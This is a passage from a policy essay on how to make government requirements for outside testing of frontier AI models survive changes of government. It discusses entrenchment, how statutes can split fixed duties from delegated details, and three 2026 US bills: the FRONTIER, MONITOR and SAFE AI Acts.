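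A law that Congress can't override would help more. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would still apply if Congress overrode every state law, and a developer that sells the same model in Europe and America would have to keep most of its safety procedures. Europe also has enough customers that few large developers would give them up. Australia is too small a market to rely on that, so its rules will probably be easier to enforce if they require what developers already do elsewhere.

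It also matters whether the laws are compatible. A company can satisfy both California and New York by reporting every incident within 72 hours, so the different deadlines add little work. Complying would take much more work if the states defined an incident differently and required separate investigations. Companies would then have good reason to ask Congress to override all the laws, so the additional laws would have weakened the commitment they were meant to protect.

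CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* argues that incompatible rules are the new reality and that companies should learn to navigate them. The article is mainly about how banks, hospitals and city governments use AI, where rules may well need to differ. Its reasoning applies less to testing whether a frontier model can write computer viruses, because the model has the same abilities in Sydney as in San Francisco.

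Governments have also tried to support each other's testing directly. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission started the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members run joint tests and work on common methods, but the network cannot make a developer hand over a model. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, the same month that Australia promised in its new plan to take part.

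A network of national AI testing institutes can preserve expertise. If one government neglects its institute, researchers elsewhere still know how to run the tests, as those at the British institute did in 2026 while its American counterpart stopped publishing. But most of the models the institutes want to test belong to a few American companies. If the US government told those companies to stop sharing unreleased models abroad, most of the institutes would lose access at once.

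## What to fix in law and what to leave open

Helping a safety commitment outlast its authors is only worthwhile if later governments shouldn't be completely free to drop it. Many people think they should be. Lawyers use the word *entrenchment* for making a law or policy harder to change than usual, and the argument against entrenching AI rules goes like this:

1. Voters may change their minds, and a new majority has as much right to decide as the old one had.
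2. Early rules may be wrong, because lawmakers write them before they know much about the risks.
3. AI changes so fast that a rule that works today may not work in two years.
4. Rules that are hard to change therefore do harm.

### Voters, mistakes and speed

British and American lawyers mostly accept the democratic part of this argument and hold that one legislature can't bind the next. Posner and Vermeule challenged that view in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They argue that entrenchment is no more objectionable than common practices such as creating a benefit programme or delegating power to an agency, which also limit what later legislatures can realistically do. Levinson and Sachs describe in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) how politicians achieve the same effect without a special voting rule, for instance by passing policies that strengthen their allies.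 Airline deregulation was hard to reverse even though no special rule protected it.

A ban on formal entrenchment therefore protects new majorities less than it seems to. But that doesn't make entrenchment fair, because a critic can reply that voters should be suspicious of both formal and informal entrenchment.

A better answer for AI safety is that doing nothing can also bind later governments. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no later government can recall the copies. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of research on national control over AI, uses the term "retained option value" for the practical alternatives that remain after a commitment to a technology. A testing rule that the next government can repeal leaves it more options than a release it cannot reverse. This argument applies only to harms that are hard to undo, so it gives little support to a rule on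 labelling AI-made pictures.

The worry about mistakes is also justified, as the American rule on plant pests showed. How much it matters depends on how the harm from keeping a bad rule a little longer compares with the harm from losing a good one. The invented testing rule costs developers $200 million a year and, if it works, spares the public $1 billion in expected damage. Suppose a new government believes the rule doesn't work but must by law wait a year before ending it. If the government is right, the wait wastes $200 million. If it is wrong, the wait saves a net $800 million. The wait is therefore worthwhile, on average, if the chance that the government is wrong exceeds 20 percent. If a rule that didn't work would also keep useful products off the market, bringing its cost to $2 billion a year, that chance would have to exceed about 71 percent.

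An early rule can also be wrong because it is too weak. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that passing the bill could rule out stronger regulation later. People who want strict rules therefore also have a reason not to entrench the first law that passes.

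The most common objection is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and even supporters of regulation make it. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI policy organisation Fathom, backed one of the current bills in a statement carried by Capitol Releases but warned that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". His warning applies to computing thresholds, which go out of date, and to the tests themselves, but much less to the reason for testing. Someone outside the company should check whether a model can help make a biological weapon, however the company trained it.

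Even so, the wording of a duty can become outdated. A duty to test "before release" makes sense if a model becomes dangerous when customers get it. But if a developer first uses the model for months in its own research, much of the risk may come earlier, and a law that mentions only release would not cover it. It is safer to define the duty by the risk than by how companies currently do business.

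### Making repeal slow instead of impossible

An outdated rule does more harm when it is harder to change. Germany's constitution protects a few principles, such as human dignity, from any amendment. Nobody knows enough about testing AI models to justify protecting a test that way.

Requiring a larger majority is milder, but it works badly in an ordinary statute. Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of the House of Commons to vote for an early election. When Boris Johnson couldn't get that majority in 2019, Parliament called the election by passing a short act, which needed only a simple majority.

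Other devices leave the government free to repeal a rule but make repeal slow, visible and costly:

- **A waiting period** between announcing a change and making it, so that opponents have time to object.
- **A published assessment** of what the rule has achieved, with the evidence on both sides.
- **A duty to reply** to an independent adviser, as ministers must under Britain's Climate Change Act.
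- **A recorded vote** in the full legislature instead of a minister's signature.

These procedures mainly restrain ministers and agencies, because a legislature can abolish them along with the rule they protect. They are still useful, because most setbacks to AI safety commitments so far have come from presidents and ministers. The delay to the EU AI Act is an exception.

These procedures also slow down a government that has found a real mistake. A sensible law would let officials quickly suspend a harmful detail of a duty but require the longer procedure to end the duty itself.

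### Fixed duties with open details

The usual compromise is for the law to set the duty, the responsible body, and that body's access and reporting, while officials update the technical details. Energy policy has the same problem, because power stations last for decades while knowledge about pollution and prices keeps changing. *Designing a Durable Energy Policy* (Carlson and Fri, 2013) looks for policies that can last that long and still adapt to new information.

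The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to limit common pollutants to levels that protect public health. It lets the agency choose those levels, but the agency must review them every five years with advice from a committee of scientists. The agency set the yearly limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 and lowered it to 12 in 2012, without a new act of Congress. In 2011 President Obama stopped the agency from tightening the limit for ozone, but the duty to review remained, and the agency tightened the limit in 2015. The reviews have often been late, though, and courts have had to order the agency to finish them.

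The table divides a duty to test AI models in the same way.

| Part | Fixed in the statute | Left to officials |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | An outside body tests powerful models before anyone relies on them | Which dangerous abilities to test for |
| Body | A named institute with no job promoting AI | Its internal organisation |
| Access | A right to examine the model, including with its safeguards off | Secure ways of doing so |
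| Reporting | A public summary of every test | Which details would help an attacker |
| Coverage | Models that could cause mass harm, with a starting threshold | The current threshold |
| Methods | A duty to keep them up to date | The tests |

The EU AI Act already leaves some details outside the law. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, a LessWrong post, points out that the law recognises the code but doesn't include it. An American bill from 2025 went further and left open what kind of regulation should follow. The bill, whose text is on Congress.wiki, would have had officials run a testing programme and then recommend standards, certification and licensing based on the results. This approach suits a government that knows little about AI, but it gives opponents a second chance to block regulation,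 because Congress would have to act on the recommendations.

A change in the recent American drafts shows why the split is useful. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft of June 2026, counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another LessWrong post, objects that a revenue test could exempt Safe Superintelligence, a major developer with nothing on sale. In July, the FRONTIER Act, a bill that grew out of the draft, defined a frontier developer without mentioning revenue. Sponsors fixed the problem in seven weeks because the draft wasn't law yet, whereas correcting it after enactment would have needed another act of Congress.

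### How open details invite conversion

This compromise leaves officials a lot of discretion, which in Mahoney and Thelen's theory makes conversion more likely. A new secretary could keep the testing duty and set the threshold so high that no model reaches it, or replace hard tests with a questionnaire.

Lawmakers can reduce the risk by stating the threshold's purpose in the law, so that a court can recognise a number that defeats it. They can also set a default that applies until officials agree on something better, so that officials cannot disable the duty by never issuing a regulation. Finally, they can make rules harder to loosen than to tighten, although a rule that was too strict from the start will then stay too strict for longer.

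Outside experts help only if somebody has to act on their findings. Tran calls this "authoritative corrigibility", and it depends on whether evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to order a correction. A scientific panel that only sends letters to a minister doesn't meet this standard. It would come closer if its warnings required the minister, within 60 days, to change the rule or publish reasons for keeping it, because a court could enforce that deadline.

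The testers' independence matters just as much. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for still relying entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. A company that picks its own tester can pick a lenient one, so someone else should assign testers even if the company pays.

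Publication makes conversion visible, but the federal testing scheme of August 2026 lacks it. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the campaign group Protect Democracy criticised the scheme as several agencies were sued over its undisclosed details. If a statute required a public summary of every test, journalists would notice when the summaries stopped or became vague, and they wouldn't need a lawsuit to find out what the scheme was.

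None of these safeguards helps if the institute has no staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on a blueprint for federal rules, argues that a testing requirement binds only as far as the American institute, CAISI, can keep up with new models. Suppose one full test takes six specialists two months, which is one person-year of work. An institute with 20 specialists can then test 20 models a year, and if 30 arrive it must delay or skip ten, or test all 30 less thoroughly. Charging developers a fee per model could pay for the tests and let the institute hire as its work grows, without waiting for the next budget.

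### One testing duty in four forms

Suppose a government wants developers to test their strongest models for dangerous capabilities before release. It could put that commitment in any of four forms, shown below with invented wording.

- **Strategy sentence.** "We will work with developers to ensure that the most powerful models undergo testing before release."
- **Executive order.** "The Secretary of Commerce shall require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their test results before release."
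- **Agency programme.** "The institute will test models that developers submit under voluntary agreements, and will publish a summary of each test."
- **Statute with a delegated threshold.** "No developer may release a covered model, or use it in its own operations, until the institute has tested it. The institute shall decide by regulation which models are covered."

| Version | Layering | Drift | Conversion | Displacement | What would help most |
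|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy sentence | A later promise of faster releases contradicts it | Everyone forgets it as new models appear | Officials count a company's own checks as "testing" | The next strategy leaves it out | A named body and a deadline, so that failure shows |
| Executive order | A second order creates a fast track | Efficient models fall below 10²⁶ | Officials use the reports for trade policy | The next president replaces it with a voluntary scheme | Finishing useful work early, such as published test methods |
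| Agency programme | Ministers add export and certification work | Companies submit their older models only | A new mandate turns the testers into promoters | Another agency takes over the work in secret | A mandate and budget line set by the legislature |
| Statute | Exemptions accumulate for firms that test themselves | The institute never updates the threshold | A new director raises the threshold out of reach | The legislature passes a weaker law instead | A starting threshold and limits on loosening it |

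The executive order works fastest of the four. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers at the start of December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. No statute could work in four weeks, but the next president can drop an order just as quickly.

Only the statute version can require a company to hand over a model without relying on a power in another law. The invented text above still needs five more clauses.

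To prevent **layering**, the statute should make the institute responsible for deciding whether another body's test can replace its own. A second agency could then add a test for its own field, but a company couldn't use an easier test to avoid the harder one. One reporting form for all agencies would also keep later additions from multiplying the paperwork.

To guard against drift, the law should set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that halves every year unless the institute adopts a different one. After three years without a decision, the threshold would be 1.25 × 10²⁵. That may be too low, but developers would then want the institute to review it, whereas they benefit from the lack of review when the threshold is fixed. The institute would also need the power to apply the law to an individual dangerous model below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

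**To prevent conversion**, the statute should bar the institute from promoting AI products or defending companies against foreign rules. Before raising the threshold, the institute should have to publish its test evidence, get the scientific panel's opinion and wait 90 days. In the United States, Congress could stop the change during those 90 days only by passing a law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't give one chamber a veto over such decisions. A fixed term for the director would also help, though the court has since limited how far Congress can protect officials from dismissal.

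To discourage governments from neglecting the institute, the law should place the testing duty on developers as well. If it only instructs the institute to test models, a government can underfund the institute and models will be released untested. If the law also bars developers from releasing a model until the test is complete, underfunding will delay releases, and the developers themselves will ask for the institute to have more staff. They may also ask for repeal, so the law should let an approved outside laboratory do the test when the institute misses its deadline.

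No clause can stop a later legislature from **displacing the law**. But the law can take effect quickly, so that developers have already paid to comply before the next election, and it can leave state laws in force as a backup. It can also require a public assessment every five years, which would give supporters evidence to use in a debate over repeal. Opponents should be able to use the assessment too if it finds that the tests catch nothing.

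Most of this protection depends on people outside the institute noticing a failure and having the right to act on it. They cannot enforce the sentence in the strategy, and the agency programme gives them only published results.

### The three bills in Congress

As of 5 December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

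The FRONTIER Act is the oldest, and it came out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have written CAISI into law with a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft gave CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Those terms would protect CAISI's existence better than its purpose, since each new secretary could pick a director with different priorities, and the funding would end in the first year of the next presidential term.

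Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Its duties vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November Trahan issued a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal backer. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision added a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more powerful successors. The list of risks needed an addition within four months, which is a good argument for letting officials extend such a list by regulation.

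Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent verification organisations to test models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called in September for truly independent monitors in every AI company.

The SAFE AI Act exists only as a discussion draft, which Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published on 2 December. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the Act would impose fines for violations and calls the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes".

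| Bill | Layering | Drift | Conversion | Displacement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | State and federal audits may use different standards | The July version put 10²⁶ operations in its definition of a frontier model | Companies may favour lenient verifiers, as there are no binding federal standards | A later law could replace the audits with self-reports | Stronger state laws stay in force |
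| MONITOR Act | Approval may come on top of the voluntary scheme and export controls | Risk may shift to models that companies use but don't release | Officials could use approval to reward or punish companies | Developers may blame approvals for delays and seek a weaker law | A model stays off the market until someone approves it |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI may get more tasks than it has staff for | Models will change during the 18 months before most duties start | A new secretary could set weak standards or misuse the power to block | Congress could swap the duties for weaker ones before they start | Evaluators with direct access; liability that courts enforce |

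The FRONTIER Act depends most on the good faith of its verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the July version's computing threshold counted both the original training run and any substantial modification afterwards. This closes one loophole but still leaves out efficient models that needed too little computing to reach it. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the July version included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, but officials could use it on such a model only if they knew about the model.

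The MONITOR Act protects best against neglect because it requires a licence before a model is released, whereas under a power to block, a model is released unless an official acts. A government therefore can't weaken the licensing rule by doing nothing. But it can approve every model without reviewing it, and a backlog would put it under pressure to do so. Licensing is also the easiest of the three systems to turn against a company the government dislikes. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the administration already does. If so, a statute with public criteria and a right of appeal would be an improvement on private letters, even for people who dislike licensing.

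On access, the SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to the invented statute, and it covers models that a company uses internally. It also gives officials the most discretion. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A cautious director and a reckless one could run very different policies under that clause. The liability rule, which would make developers answer for their models' unintended actions against third parties, is harder to convert because victims could sue no matter who ran the Commerce Department. But the Institute for Security and Technology warns that turning liability for severe harms into a workable standard is the hardest part of such a regime to settle.

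The timetable is a bigger problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law on 1 July 2027, they would take effect on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next presidential inauguration. No developer would have to comply with them before then, and the European rules on hiring and lending were easy to postpone at that same stage.

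None of the three bills will be easy to pass. Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). All unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has one formal Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

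Sponsors who start again in January could shorten the 18-month timeline for outside testing, the part that matters most. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be faster than building a private assessment industry. A revised SAFE AI Act could therefore give evaluators access to those laboratories within 90 days, while officials took the full 18 months to write binding standards. CAISI would have to hire quickly, and its first tests would be rough. But by January 2029 the developers would have more than a year's experience of outside testing, and a new president would have to end a working program rather than cancel a plan.
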